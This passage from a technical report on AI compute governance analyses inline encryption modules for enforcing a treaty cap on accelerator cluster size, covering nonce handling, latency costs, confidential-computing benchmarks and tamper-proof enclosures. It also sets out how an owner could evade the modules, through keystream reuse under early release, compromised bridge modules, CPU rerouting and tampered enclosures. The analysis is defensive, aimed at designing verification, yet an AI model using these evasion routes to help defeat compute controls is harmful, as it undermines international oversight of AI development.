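An eight-byte counter solves the problem. It has 2⁶⁴ values, enough for 333 years at the H100's rate and about 100 years at Rubin's. In their rules for using AES-GCM with IPsec, a common standard for encrypting internet traffic, Viega and McGrew require an eight-byte value that never repeats under a given key and recommend a counter as the most natural way to produce it. The remaining four bytes of the nonce can identify the pipeline. Dozens of pipelines would encrypt under the same sender's key, and without those identifiers, two that started counting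 from zero would immediately produce the same nonces.

The module still has to protect the counter. Rambus leaves the surrounding system to generate nonces and replace keys, and its circuit only reports counter overflows. In ITX, the compiler that prepares the training program assigns every nonce. Under a treaty, that compiler would belong to the state that the module is supposed to restrict, so the module has to do the counting itself. It could keep the session key and the counter in volatile memory, so that cutting the power would erase both. Its designers would then have to prevent an attacker from resetting the counter alone, for instance by briefly disturbing the voltage.

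Modules would still change keys periodically, to limit how much data a stolen key exposes and to shut out accelerators that lose their approval. Each module could briefly hold both the old and new keys and mark every packet with the key it uses, so that training isn't interrupted. *100 Gbit/s AES-GCM Cryptography Engine for Optical Transport Network Systems* (Mobilon and Arantes, 2021) describes a design, prototyped in 40-nanometer silicon, that can change keys without interrupting traffic. Synopsys's UALink design also supports key rotation and can derive new keys as it runs. Deriving each key from the last would avoid another million key deliveries, but a thief who had one key could derive all the later ones.

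Nonces and tags also take up room on the link. An eight-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag add 24 bytes to each packet, which is about 9% for a 256-byte packet but only 0.6% for a 4,096-byte packet. ITX uses 32 of every 1,024 bytes for them. A circuit that encrypts at "line rate" can therefore reduce how much useful data the link carries. Designers can recover some of this capacity by leaving out nonces that the receiver can work out from packet order, or by using one tag for several packets.

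### Checking only some of the traffic

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a module unable to encrypt all its traffic could leave all of it unencrypted and authenticate a random sample. The sender privately gives the receiver a key and a random seed that determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication tag. For example, the modules might use the seed to draw a number between 0 and 2,000, skip that many blocks, authenticate the next one and repeat, which would cover about one block in a thousand. The remaining blocks carry fake tags, so an attacker without the seed cannot tell which blocks are protected. The receiver checks a random portion of the genuine tags.

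If only one block in a thousand were authenticated, Rubin's NVLink would have 12 Gb/s to authenticate in each direction. CAST sells a 27,631-gate circuit that could handle this, and two of them would be about 500 times smaller than the circuits for full encryption. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the circuits all the time, so that their power use does not reveal which blocks matter. They also suggest that when a check fails, the module should slow the connection down after an unpredictable delay, because otherwise an attacker could use a spare module to find out which changes go unnoticed. Especially important messages, such as those that describe the training run to other modules, could always carry a genuine tag.

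How well sampling works depends on how much an attacker changes. Suppose the receiver checks one in ten of the genuine tags, or one block in 10,000 overall. To insert a gigabyte of gradients in 256-byte blocks, an unapproved accelerator would have to forge about 3.9 million blocks. The receiver would check about 390 of them, and the chance that it would check none is e⁻³⁹⁰, effectively zero. But an attacker who altered ten blocks would escape detection 99.9% of the time. Sampling could therefore stop outsiders from contributing substantially to a training run, but not a saboteur who needed to change only a few numbers.

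Even perfect sampling could not by itself enforce a cap on cluster size, because the data stays readable. An unapproved accelerator on the same network could ignore the tags, read the cluster's gradients and keep its own copy of the model up to date. Its module could be programmed to discard data from other clusters, but the owner could tap the wire and feed the data to an accelerator with no module.

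Sampling would also save little power in a separate module on NVLink. It would cut most of the 18 W that encryption needs on a Rubin GPU, but all the traffic would still have to pass through both sets of ports on the module, which draw 120 W.

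## How much delay encryption adds to training

An inline module can encrypt data at a link's full speed and still slow training, because each message arrives slightly later and accelerators that need one another's results have to wait. Good hardware would probably add about 200 nanoseconds per message, which matters little for large exchanges of gradients but more for small messages. Tests of NVIDIA's confidential computing show much larger slowdowns, but much of the slowdown comes from software and from copying data through the CPU.

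### Where the delay comes from

The cipher itself can add almost no delay, because a module can prepare the AES output before the data arrives. Petrie and Aarne expect specialized hardware to do this with close to zero delay. Without this preparation, a standard AES-GCM circuit running at 1 GHz adds at least 14 nanoseconds (ns), according to *Latency Considerations of IDE Deployment on CXL Interconnects*, a Rambus article in Semiconductor Engineering. That figure would match AES-256's 14 rounds at one round per clock cycle.

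Rambus says an extra 14 ns could increase the delay of Compute Express Link (CXL), a low-latency relative of PCIe, by 40% or more. It also says its own CXL controller encrypts with no added delay. Rambus sells the controller, but the claim is plausible for a link with one sender at each end. In a cluster of 1,024 accelerators, a module's next packet could come from any of 1,023 senders. To be ready for any of them, the module would have to store about 4 megabytes of AES output, enough for one 4,096-byte packet from each.

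The authentication check takes longer because the tag covers the whole packet. A 4,096-byte packet takes 82 ns to arrive at an H100's NIC, and a module that holds the data until the check finishes delays the first byte by at least that long.

CXL lets designers choose whether data must wait for its integrity check. *Compute Express Link™ (CXL™) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021) describes a "containment" mode, which holds data until its tag passes, and a "skid" mode, which releases data immediately and checks it afterwards. In the newer CXL 3 standard, containment mode sends a 12-byte tag for every two 256-byte units of data and skid mode sends one for every 32 units, according to Cadence. Skid mode therefore saves bandwidth as well as time, because its tags add 0.15% to the data, compared with 2.3% in containment mode.

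If a module releases packets before checking their tags, an accelerator may use altered data, and a false gradient could enter the sum and spread to every copy of the model. A module could guard against this by releasing most packets immediately but holding back the last packet of each exchange until every tag has passed. The accelerators could not finish adding up the gradients without that packet, so if a check failed, they would have to repeat one step.

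Early release also gives the owner a narrow way to cheat. If the owner knows what its approved accelerators are sending, it can XOR that data with the encrypted version to recover the AES output, then use that output to encrypt data from an unapproved accelerator. The tag would be wrong, but the receiving module would release the data before the check finished. CXL limits how much data can get through this way, because after a failed check the receiver drops all further traffic until someone resets the link, which also resets the keys. If about 8 kilobytes got through each time, sending a gigabyte would take more than 120,000 resets. A module that discarded only the bad packet and kept accepting traffic would let much more through.

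A separate module also adds delay at its ports. *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* (2023) gives a delay of 21–25 ns for a round trip through a CXL port, in which data goes in once and out once. A message also enters and leaves a module once, so a module at each end of a link would add 42–50 ns in total. Long connections may also need retimers, chips that clean up a signal and send it on. The CXL paper estimates 15 ns for a round trip over a link with retimers. Marvell's *MACsec for Scale Across Networking* warns that an Ethernet encryption chip placed beside the main chip would probably need a retimer as well.

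Fast links also send data in blocks with extra bits that let the receiver repair errors, and the receiver must wait for a whole block before it can start repairing them. On 400 Gb/s Ethernet this takes about 26 ns. Two separate modules turn one link into three, so each message waits for two more blocks. A module that replaces the NIC adds no links, so it avoids both this delay and the port delay.

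Sending the tags takes almost no time. MACsec, the standard encryption for Ethernet links, adds about 32 bytes to each packet, according to IP Infusion's *MACsec*. An H100's NIC sends those bytes in 0.64 ns.

| Source of delay | Two separate modules | Two modules replacing NICs |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 0–28 ns | 0–28 ns |
| Holding a 4,096-byte packet for its check | 82 ns | 82 ns |
| Ports | 42–50 ns | None |
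| Error correction | 52 ns | None |
| Tag bytes | Under 1 ns | Under 1 ns |
| Total | About 180–210 ns | About 80–110 ns |

This budget is rough because it combines figures for different kinds of link and leaves out retimers and key lookup time. Early release would remove most of the 82 ns. Line-rate claims for encrypting NICs don't help estimate the delay because they concern throughput.

*Physical Layer Encryption for Industrial Ethernet in Gigabit Optical Links* (2024) describes a prototype that took a measured 192 ns to encrypt Ethernet traffic and about as long to decrypt it. The prototype ran at only 1 Gb/s, on a reconfigurable chip. A byte takes 8 ns to send at that speed, so 192 ns is the time needed to send 24 bytes. A circuit that handled one byte per clock cycle and had the same 24-byte delay would take 24 ns at 1 GHz. The prototype added no bytes to the traffic, so it had no room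 for an authentication tag.

### What 200 nanoseconds does to an exchange

The effect on training depends on how often accelerators have to wait for a message. In a ring all-reduce, the usual way to add up gradients, N accelerators each divide their data into N chunks. They pass partial sums around the ring for N − 1 steps, until each holds the total for one chunk, and then pass the totals around for another N − 1 steps. The time this takes is approximately:

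T = 2(N − 1)a + 2((N − 1)/N)S/B

Here a is the fixed delay of each step, S is the data each accelerator contributes, and B is the bandwidth in one direction. Encryption increases a, and the ring incurs the added delay 2(N − 1) times.

In an example with eight H100s connected by NVLink at 450 GB/s, an exchange takes 14 steps, each with a fixed delay of 1 microsecond (µs). If encryption adds 200 ns to each step, the exchange takes 2.8 µs longer, regardless of how much data is sent.

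| Data per accelerator | Without encryption | With encryption | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 KB | 14.2 µs | 17.0 µs | 20% |
| 32 MB | 138.4 µs | 141.2 µs | 2% |

Tensor parallelism can involve both large and small transfers. Suppose a model represents each token as 8,192 16-bit numbers, or 16 KB. Accelerators training on 2,000 tokens at a time exchange about 32 MB after a layer, while those generating the next token for four chatbot users exchange only 64 KB. Encryption on NVLink would slow down a chatbot more than a training run because it adds proportionally more delay to small transfers.

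Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model, also produce small messages when those parts are on different accelerators. In pipeline parallelism, the delay occurs only once each time one accelerator passes activations to the next. Data parallelism is the least sensitive to the delay because it exchanges large blocks of gradients and can send some while the accelerators are still calculating others.

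A cap on cluster size mainly concerns data parallelism across the scale-out network. If 1,024 H100s each contribute 1 GB of gradients through 50 GB/s NICs, in 2,046 steps with a fixed delay of 5 µs each, the exchange takes about 50 milliseconds. If encryption adds 200 ns to each step, the exchange takes 0.4 milliseconds longer. MACsec's extra bytes add another 0.3 milliseconds, making the exchange 1.4% slower in total. If accelerators spent a fifth of their time waiting for gradients, training would slow down by about 0.3%.

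### An emulation with slowdowns of up to 82 times

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) report very different results in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They trained two image-recognition models (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) and four language models (two sizes each of BERT and GPT-2) on two, four and eight GPUs. Every GPU held a full copy of the model and exchanged gradients through a ring all-reduce.

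With two GPUs, encryption made a training step take between 2 times as long (ResNet-50) and 17 times as long (GPT-2 Large). With four GPUs, a step took 8.7 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. With eight, those figures rose to 16 and 81.8. Part of this growth would occur in any encrypted ring, because each GPU in a ring of N encrypts or decrypts data 4(N − 1) times per exchange, which is 4 times with two GPUs and 28 times with eight.

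However, these GPUs did not use NVIDIA's encryption. NVIDIA had not released drivers for this kind of multi-GPU training, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption with programs that ran AES-GCM on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. When they compared this emulation with NVIDIA's confidential mode on a single H100, training times differed by up to 16% for the ResNet models and by an average of 1.3% for BERT and GPT-2. This comparison only weakly supports the main results, because a single GPU does not exchange gradients with other GPUs.

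The study's tuning experiment suggests that the software caused most of the slowdown. When Lee and colleagues increased the size of each GPT-2 XL transfer from 44 MB to 123 MB, the time needed to secure it rose by only 8%. A circuit running at line rate would take almost three times as long on the larger transfer, so most of the emulation's delay at 44 MB had little to do with the amount of data. Using transfers of about 430 MB reduced the number per step from 145 to 9 and cut the four-GPU slowdown from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. The GPT-2 tests also gave each GPU only one training example at a time, which left very little computation to overlap with the exchanges.

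### Measurements with real encryption hardware

Two tests used NVIDIA's real confidential mode for training on eight GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covers the B200. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) covers the newer B300 and the older H200, a Hopper chip whose NVLink traffic stays unencrypted. The table shows the loss of throughput, which for the B200 is calculated from step times.

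| GPUs | Training run | NVLink encrypted? | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | Yes | 12% |
| B200 | Same model, 8-bit numbers | Yes | 19% |
| B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | Yes | 10% |
| B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | Yes | 21% |
| B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | Yes | 30% |
| H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | No | 18% |
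| H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | No | 32% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the B200's lost training throughput to encrypting traffic between GPUs. The H200 results cast doubt on this, because those GPUs lost at least as much throughput without NVLink encryption. The comparison is rough because the models and software differed, but link encryption clearly isn't the only cause.

Communication with the CPU also adds delay. The CPU starts each calculation by sending the GPU a command, and on Verma and Drean's B300s, confidential mode raised the time to issue one from 7.4 to 26 µs. This slows LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, more than training all the weights, because LoRA does less computation per step but needs many of the same commands.

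Encryption also makes copying data between the CPU and GPU much slower. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a drop from 55 to 11 GB/s on a B300, while the GPU's own arithmetic ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Copying slowed because copies that would normally run in parallel had to wait for one another. The cipher was not the bottleneck, since turning off the CPU's widest encryption instructions reduced speed by only another 3.4%. Changing one software setting so the program stopped trying to overlap copies recovered 57% of the throughput lost when running a language model.

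Confidential mode also adds a large fixed delay to exchanges between GPUs, and the cipher seems to account for little of it. Verma and Drean found that the mode added 10–15 µs to each small exchange on the B300, where NVLink was encrypted, and 9–13 µs on the H200, where it was not. They suspect that firmware prepares each operation separately. That would also explain why a short write from one B200 to another took 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs in Asad and Grunseid's test. If every step in the eight-GPU example above incurred an extra 10 µs, the effect would be 50 times that of the assumed 200 ns.

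Encryption probably accounts for some of the lost bandwidth. Large transfers lost 11% on the B300 and 6% on the H200. Asad and Grunseid put the loss for an all-reduce at 10%, but their measured speeds, 185 and 156 GB/s, imply 16%. Tags and nonces may explain part of the loss, since they can take up about 9% of a link's bandwidth when packets are small. Blackwell's confidential mode also stops NVLink switches from adding up numbers in transit, which causes some of the loss.

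All three teams work for companies in the confidential computing business. Verma and Drean's training figures come from one run in each mode, so small differences between the modes mean little. For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to running without encryption, which is a marketing claim rather than a measurement.

An inline module would avoid several of these delays. The accelerator could run in its ordinary mode, with normal commands and copying, and the module would encrypt data only after it left the chip. The difference is greatest between servers, where Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and its NIC, so the data has to pass through the CPU at each end. They measured about 10 GB/s on the encrypted path between CPU and GPU. At that speed, the 1 GB exchange among 1,024 accelerators would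 take 210 milliseconds instead of 50. A NIC-based module could still read the accelerator's memory directly and encrypt at full speed. A newer standard, TDISP, could eventually give confidential mode a direct path as well, by establishing trust between the GPU and NIC.

### The missing measurement

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that published research had not yet addressed the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. Asad and Grunseid's results, dated two months later, do not settle the question, because they tested only one server and put the encryption circuits inside the GPU. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s over encrypted NVLink but did not repeat the test without encryption. Dhar and colleagues did not test their external security controller on training. The estimate of 1.4% for a gradient exchange therefore relies on figures for separate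 components.

A laboratory could measure much of the delay that encryption adds using equipment already on sale. It could connect a few dozen servers through NICs that encrypt at line rate, run the same all-reduce with encryption on and off for message sizes from 64 KB to 1 GB, and then make the same comparison with a full training run. This would measure the delay from the cipher, the authentication check and the tags. Measuring a separate module on NVLink would be harder, because someone would first have to build one that works with NVIDIA's proprietary protocol.

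The test should record the slowest messages as well as the average, since the whole cluster waits for the last accelerator. If each module stalled during one training step in 10,000, perhaps while changing keys, a trial with two modules could easily miss the stalls, but a cluster of 1,024 modules would be delayed in almost 10% of its steps.

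## Whether chips can be connected around the module

Inline encryption limits the size of a cluster only if data cannot go around it. Every route between the memories of two accelerators that a treaty is meant to keep apart must either pass through encryption that the operator does not control or be too slow to matter for training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a measure of "too slow": links between pods should make a large training run take about 100 times as long. Suppose an H100 normally spends a fifth of its time exchanging gradients through its 50 GB/s NIC. For the whole run to take 100 times as long, each exchange must take k times as long, where

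0.8 + 0.2k = 100, so k ≈ 500

The bandwidth would therefore have to fall to about 0.1 GB/s. This limit applies to all open routes combined, since an owner can use several at once. It also applies to a whole group of accelerators that share fast links, since the group can add up its gradients internally and send out a single total. Developers who adapt their methods to slow links may need even less bandwidth, so staying below 0.1 GB/s does not guarantee that the condition holds, but a much faster route clearly breaks it.

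A cap on cluster size is easier to protect than a secret because slow routes around the module don't threaten the cap. Cankaya and colleagues warn that an owner could send signals out of a sealed data center by radio, through power lines or with heat. They estimate that faked hardware failures in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could carry about one kilobit a day. That is enough to leak a password, but sending a gigabyte of gradients would take about 22,000 years.

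### What each placement leaves open

If the module is on the scale-out network, chips can still be connected around it through NVLink and PCIe. Today NVLink joins at most a rack of 72 GPUs, which hardly matters if the cap is in the thousands. But NVIDIA's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* mentions future NVLink networks of up to 1,152 accelerators. One of those would exceed a cap of 1,024 without sending any data through a NIC.

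PCIe connects the chip to the CPU, which has its own network connections. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* describes three separate networks for eight-GPU HGX B300 servers: one for traffic between GPUs, one for the CPUs and one for management. A module that covers only the first network leaves the other two available as routes between chips.

Recent NICs cover more of these routes than older ones. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 contains a PCIe switch, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 SuperNIC PCIe Gen6 800G NIC Detailed* (2025) reports that the NIC connects to the GPU, the CPU and a solid-state drive in a GB300 rack. In HGX B300 servers, eight of these NICs sit on the GPU board and do the PCIe switching that separate chips used to do, according to ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA HGX B300 NVL16 is Massively Different*. A module built into such a NIC could encrypt or restrict data going to the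 CPU and the drive as well as to the network.

There are two problems with relying on this. First, the GPU in GB300 racks also has a direct link to the CPU, NVLink-C2C, which bypasses the NIC. NVIDIA's Hot Chips slides list saving bandwidth on that link as a benefit of the NIC's switch, so data can evidently take either path. Second, ServeTheHome concludes that buyers of these systems will end up with NVIDIA's NICs for traffic between GPUs. A NIC-based module was attractive mainly because someone other than the accelerator's maker could supply it, and tighter integration makes that harder.

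A module on NVLink, by contrast, leaves PCIe, the CPU and the NIC open. An H100's NIC alone has 500 times the threshold bandwidth of 0.1 GB/s. Modules on every port would cover all these routes, but data would still be readable on the wires between the accelerator and its modules. An owner could also remove the modules and connect the accelerators directly.

### Why the module needs something to hold it in place

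An unmodified accelerator works just as well without a module. GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA introduced more than a decade ago, lets other companies' devices exchange data directly with its GPUs. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* explains that the feature relies on standard PCIe and gives network cards, video capture devices and storage adapters as examples of such devices. It does not require the other device to encrypt anything. Petrie and Aarne accept that an attacker may find a retrofitted part easier to separate from the accelerator than a built-in one. Something else therefore has to prevent the owner from removing the module.

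One solution is an accelerator that exchanges data only with devices that prove their identity, as under the adjustable cap. For a cluster that mixes compliant and noncompliant chips, Baker and colleagues suggest that each compliant chip request a certificate signed by the inspectors from the other chips, or that the main CPU record the identity of every chip in the cluster. The identity requirement would have to apply to PCIe as well as NVLink, or the owner could attach an ordinary network card.

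This solution leaves cooling unchanged and makes repairs fairly easy, since a replacement chip needs only a valid certificate. On-die encryption has the same advantages and also protects the wires. The weakness of both is that every chip of a given type shares the same design, so if an attacker finds a flaw that can be exploited through software, breaking the protection on each additional chip takes almost no effort.

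Such flaws are common. Baker and colleagues report that researchers working alone on small budgets have defeated security features from leading companies. They also report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Some products have improved, such as the iPhone, whose protections are much harder to bypass now than in the early 2010s. Makers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but they cannot change code permanently written into the chip. Replacing four million H100s because of a flaw in that code would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

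An enclosure protects the wires physically and needs less help from the chip's maker. It has to contain the accelerator, the module and every port that carries readable data, so that only encrypted or very slow links cross its boundary. Exposed wiring on a circuit board is an easy target. With access to the motherboard, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a device that cost less than €50 to extract data from protected cloud servers. An attacker has to open each enclosure separately, so the total effort grows with the number of enclosures.

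### Enclosures around a chip, a tray or a rack

Erasing the module's keys when someone opens the casing would not protect a cap, because the accelerator would still work without the module. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable the accelerator as well:

- Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip. This is the easiest method to add to existing hardware.
- The maker could build in tiny one-time switches that permanently disable the chip.
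- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn out critical parts, though this is more experimental.

They also consider making the accelerator's firmware unreadable without a key derived from the intact enclosure, but one leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every accelerator.

The size of the enclosure determines which links need encryption and how often someone has to open it for repairs. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. The table applies that rate to enclosures holding one GPU, a tray of four and a rack of 72. Its last row shows how many enclosures an owner would have to open to free 16,384 accelerators.

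| | Chip | Tray of 4 | Rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that need encryption | All external links | NVLink, NICs and CPU ports | NICs and CPU ports |
| Expected failures per year | 0.18 | 0.7 | 12.6 |
| Response to a failure | Replace the chip | Replace the tray | Open the rack or lose capacity |
| Enclosures to open | 16,384 | 4,096 | 228 |

Enclosures around single chips take the most work to defeat in bulk. The factory can add them before anyone can divert the chips. But they have little room inside for a separate module, so they suit on-die encryption better than a retrofit.

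A tray fits the way technicians already work, because NVIDIA designs its racks so that they can remove one tray while the others keep running. A failed tray could go back to a supervised workshop. However, NVLink traffic leaves the tray to reach the rack's switches, so modules would have to encrypt it at the tray's boundary. On Rubin GPUs, the ports for those modules would draw about 120 W per GPU.

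A rack enclosure avoids that cost because the whole NVLink network is inside, but failed parts are harder to repair. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open a closed enclosure, and suggest installing spare accelerators to make up for failures. If every failure permanently removed a GPU, a sealed rack of 72 would have about 43 working GPUs after three years. That is pessimistic, since a restart fixes some failures, but it suggests that a sealed rack would need many spares. Spares also work better in some networks than others. In NVIDIA's racks, every GPU connects to central switches, so the others can continue when one fails. Google's TPUs pass data along a grid, so a failed chip disrupts its neighbors' routes.

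Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they can follow standard rack dimensions and don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But a false alarm in a rack enclosure could destroy 72 accelerators, worth about $2.2 million even at the H100's price. Ansari also notes that enforcement is easier to harden when it is in one guarantee processor inside one enclosure, but that this creates a single point of failure.

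Every enclosure must also let heat out. NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 W. An enclosure that runs between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds both the chip and the plate, air or liquid has to cross its boundary. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall. A rack has the most room for this equipment.

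Sensors have to cover the whole interior. The method in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) sends radio waves through a computer's casing and records how they arrive at a receiver. The recorded pattern serves as a fingerprint, and a large change in it triggers an alarm. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) points out that the signal has to reach every part of the enclosure, and that a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the enclosure to find changes the sensor would miss. Petrie and Aarne add that tests of the earlier prototype used only metal probes.

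*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for racks that meet a US National Security Agency shielding specification, to protect the weights of valuable models. The owner of such a rack wants the enclosure to keep intruders out. TamperSec, a company developing enclosures for AI hardware, aims to keep out the owner as well. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h promises protection against nanometer-scale changes to the chip, but a job advertisement is weak evidence for this.

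The best evidence for the strength of such enclosures comes from much smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public report that anyone had broken them. Attackers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost largely determines how long a cap would survive if a state openly broke the treaty.

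### Rerouting through the CPU

O'Gara and colleagues raise the objection that chips could be connected around the module over PCIe and through the CPU, though they expect this to slow training. Some commercial servers already connect GPUs this way. *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* (Denneman, 2026) describes one with four GPUs and no direct links between them. Their traffic shares PCIe switches and may pass through the CPU, which makes it slower and less predictable than NVLink traffic.

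Sending gradients through the CPU could add little delay, because an H100's PCIe connection is faster than its NIC. Suppose each eight-GPU server has one 400 Gb/s card on the frontend network. The eight GPUs can sum their gradients over NVLink and send only the total through that card. Exchanging 1 GB of gradients among 1,024 H100s this way would take about 45 milliseconds plus any delay in the CPU, compared with 50 milliseconds when every GPU uses its own NIC in one large ring. A module on the scale-out network would therefore do little to limit this exchange if GPUs could still send data through the CPU.

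The PCIe delay that O'Gara and colleagues suggest is poorly suited to stopping large transfers. In a ring of 1,024 accelerators, an exchange takes 2,046 steps, so each step would need about 12 milliseconds of extra delay to make the exchange 500 times slower. The CPU uses the same connection to start calculations, normally in a few microseconds, so a delay that long would cripple ordinary work. An owner could also cut the exchange to about 20 steps by having accelerators merge their gradients in pairs, like rounds of a tournament, and then pass the total back down. On GB300 and Rubin systems, the delay would also have to apply to the direct link between GPU and CPU.

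A bandwidth limit would work better, at least for language models. If each GPU in a rack of 72 trained on 10,000 tokens a second and each token took four bytes, the rack would need about 3 MB/s of training data, a small fraction of a 0.1 GB/s limit. Loading a one-terabyte model at that limit would take almost three hours, which is inconvenient but tolerable. Training on video would be harder.

If the CPUs are inside a rack enclosure, a module can limit the rack's external ports without slowing the connection between each CPU and its GPUs. This would not require the accelerator maker's help, but the module would have to cover every port on the rack, including those for storage and management.

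### A few bridges between clusters

O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an owner could compromise only a few modules and use them as bridges between approved clusters. Each cluster would train its own copy of the model, add up its gradients and pass the total to its bridge. The bridges would combine the totals and return the result, and the approved modules would distribute it to their own clusters as normal traffic.

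Suppose the cap is 1,024 and an owner wants to train on 16,384 accelerators. Connecting them all around their modules means defeating 16,384 modules if each accelerator has its own. With bridges, the owner splits them into 16 approved clusters and needs one compromised device in each. In general:

minimum number of bridges = accelerators wanted / cap

If defeating each module cost $1 million, bypassing them all would cost over $16 billion, about 33 times the price of the accelerators at $30,000 each. Sixteen bridges would cost $16 million, about 3% of the accelerators' price. One device might be too slow to carry a large model's gradients, so each cluster might need several. The cost would still depend mainly on how many clusters the owner joined rather than how many accelerators each contained.

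A lower cap therefore makes this kind of evasion more expensive, because the owner needs more bridges. A cap of 256 would require 64 bridges, while a cap of 4,096 would require only four. Limiting which accelerators may communicate inside a cluster would not help much, because in ordinary data parallelism every accelerator receives the full total at the end of each exchange, so any of them could be the bridge.

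If the route through the CPU is open, the CPUs can act as bridges and the owner does not need to compromise any modules.

### What inspectors could find

Because rewiring thousands of accelerators is hard to hide, inspection is the natural reply to both objections. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips under a treaty, and five of them include tamper-proof cameras. The approach the paper adopts relies on gathering the chips into monitored facilities. Against unauthorized connections between accelerators, Baker and colleagues suggest physical inspections, cameras, barriers and sensors. They also propose borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who compare a building with its plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. Data center inspectors could look for hidden cables in the same way.

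Tamper-evident seals add a check on the modules. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals were breakable, but argue that an owner could not easily defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators unnoticed. This argument is convincing for wholesale rewiring but much weaker for bridges.

Random inspections are more likely to detect tampering if the owner has altered every module than if there are only a few bridges. Suppose inspectors examine 1% of the 16,384 modules, about 164, and always recognize tampering when they see it. If every module has been altered, they are certain to find out. If there are only 16 bridges, they have about a 15% chance of examining at least one. To raise that chance to 90%, they would have to examine about 2,200 modules, or 13% of the total. Large enclosures reduce the work. With 228 sealed racks, inspectors could check the outside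 of every one.

Bridges also have to be connected to each other, and inspectors can look for that connection. If the clusters are in different buildings, the traffic has to leave through an external link, where a gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose could record it. Clusters in the same hall are harder to keep separate, because a short cable among thousands of legitimate ones might be enough to connect them. Keeping approved clusters in separate rooms, with few cables between them, would make a bridge easier to spot.

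Once a state expels the inspectors, the enclosures have to hold on their own.

### Replacement boards and switches

An owner who removes accelerators from their enclosures still has to connect them to something. This is straightforward for PCIe and Ethernet because both are open standards with many suppliers. The large connectors on NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards also follow a published specification that AMD and others use, according to ServeTheHome. This makes it easier for another company to build a server around such a board. Replacing the board itself would be harder because the replacement would also have to carry the NVLink connections between the GPUs.

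NVLink is much harder to copy. Baker and colleagues see obstacles to tapping it, and a state trying to copy it to evade a treaty would face many of the same ones. However, the state could accept lower speeds and more frequent faults than a commercial customer would.

NVIDIA (2025) opened NVLink to some other companies through its NVLink Fusion program, but accounts differ on how much it shares. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* describes a license to the designs of NVLink's ports and the protocol that runs over them. ServeTheHome's more detailed *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion* describes a narrower arrangement, in which NVIDIA licenses the short-range link between CPU and GPU but supplies full NVLink only as a finished chiplet that partners build into their own accelerators. Every node also had to contain an NVIDIA chip, apparently because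 of the license terms rather than any technical reason.

The program has grown since then. Amazon plans to support it from its Trainium4 accelerator onward, and NVIDIA offers partners its NVLink switches and racks as well as the chiplets. More engineers outside NVIDIA will therefore learn how to connect chips to NVLink, but NVIDIA still supplies the critical parts. A state without the company's help would probably struggle to make a compatible switch chip. It might instead salvage switch chips from Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which contain 36 each, and build new boards and cabling around them. That would still be difficult, but far less work than designing a switch chip.

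Other links offer less protection. UALink is an open standard, so any capable chip company could design a switch for it. A country whose own companies make accelerators, as Huawei does in China, already has the designs for their boards and links.

The difficulty of copying NVLink matters mainly if the cap is a few dozen accelerators. An owner can exceed a cap in the thousands by connecting racks or servers through ordinary network cards and switches, leaving the NVLink inside them intact.

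## How much bandwidth separate clusters need to train together

Dividing accelerators into approved pods prevents a large training run only if the pods cannot usefully train one model together. O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth communication a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems. This is true of ordinary training, which sums the gradients from all copies of the model after every step. Low-communication training needs less bandwidth because each group of accelerators trains separately for many steps before exchanging a single compressed update.

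### Many steps between updates

The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Arthur Douillard and others introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the original method before extending it. Every pod starts with the same copy of the model, and then the pods repeat four steps:

1. Each pod trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps. It uses an ordinary "inner" optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Nothing passes between pods.
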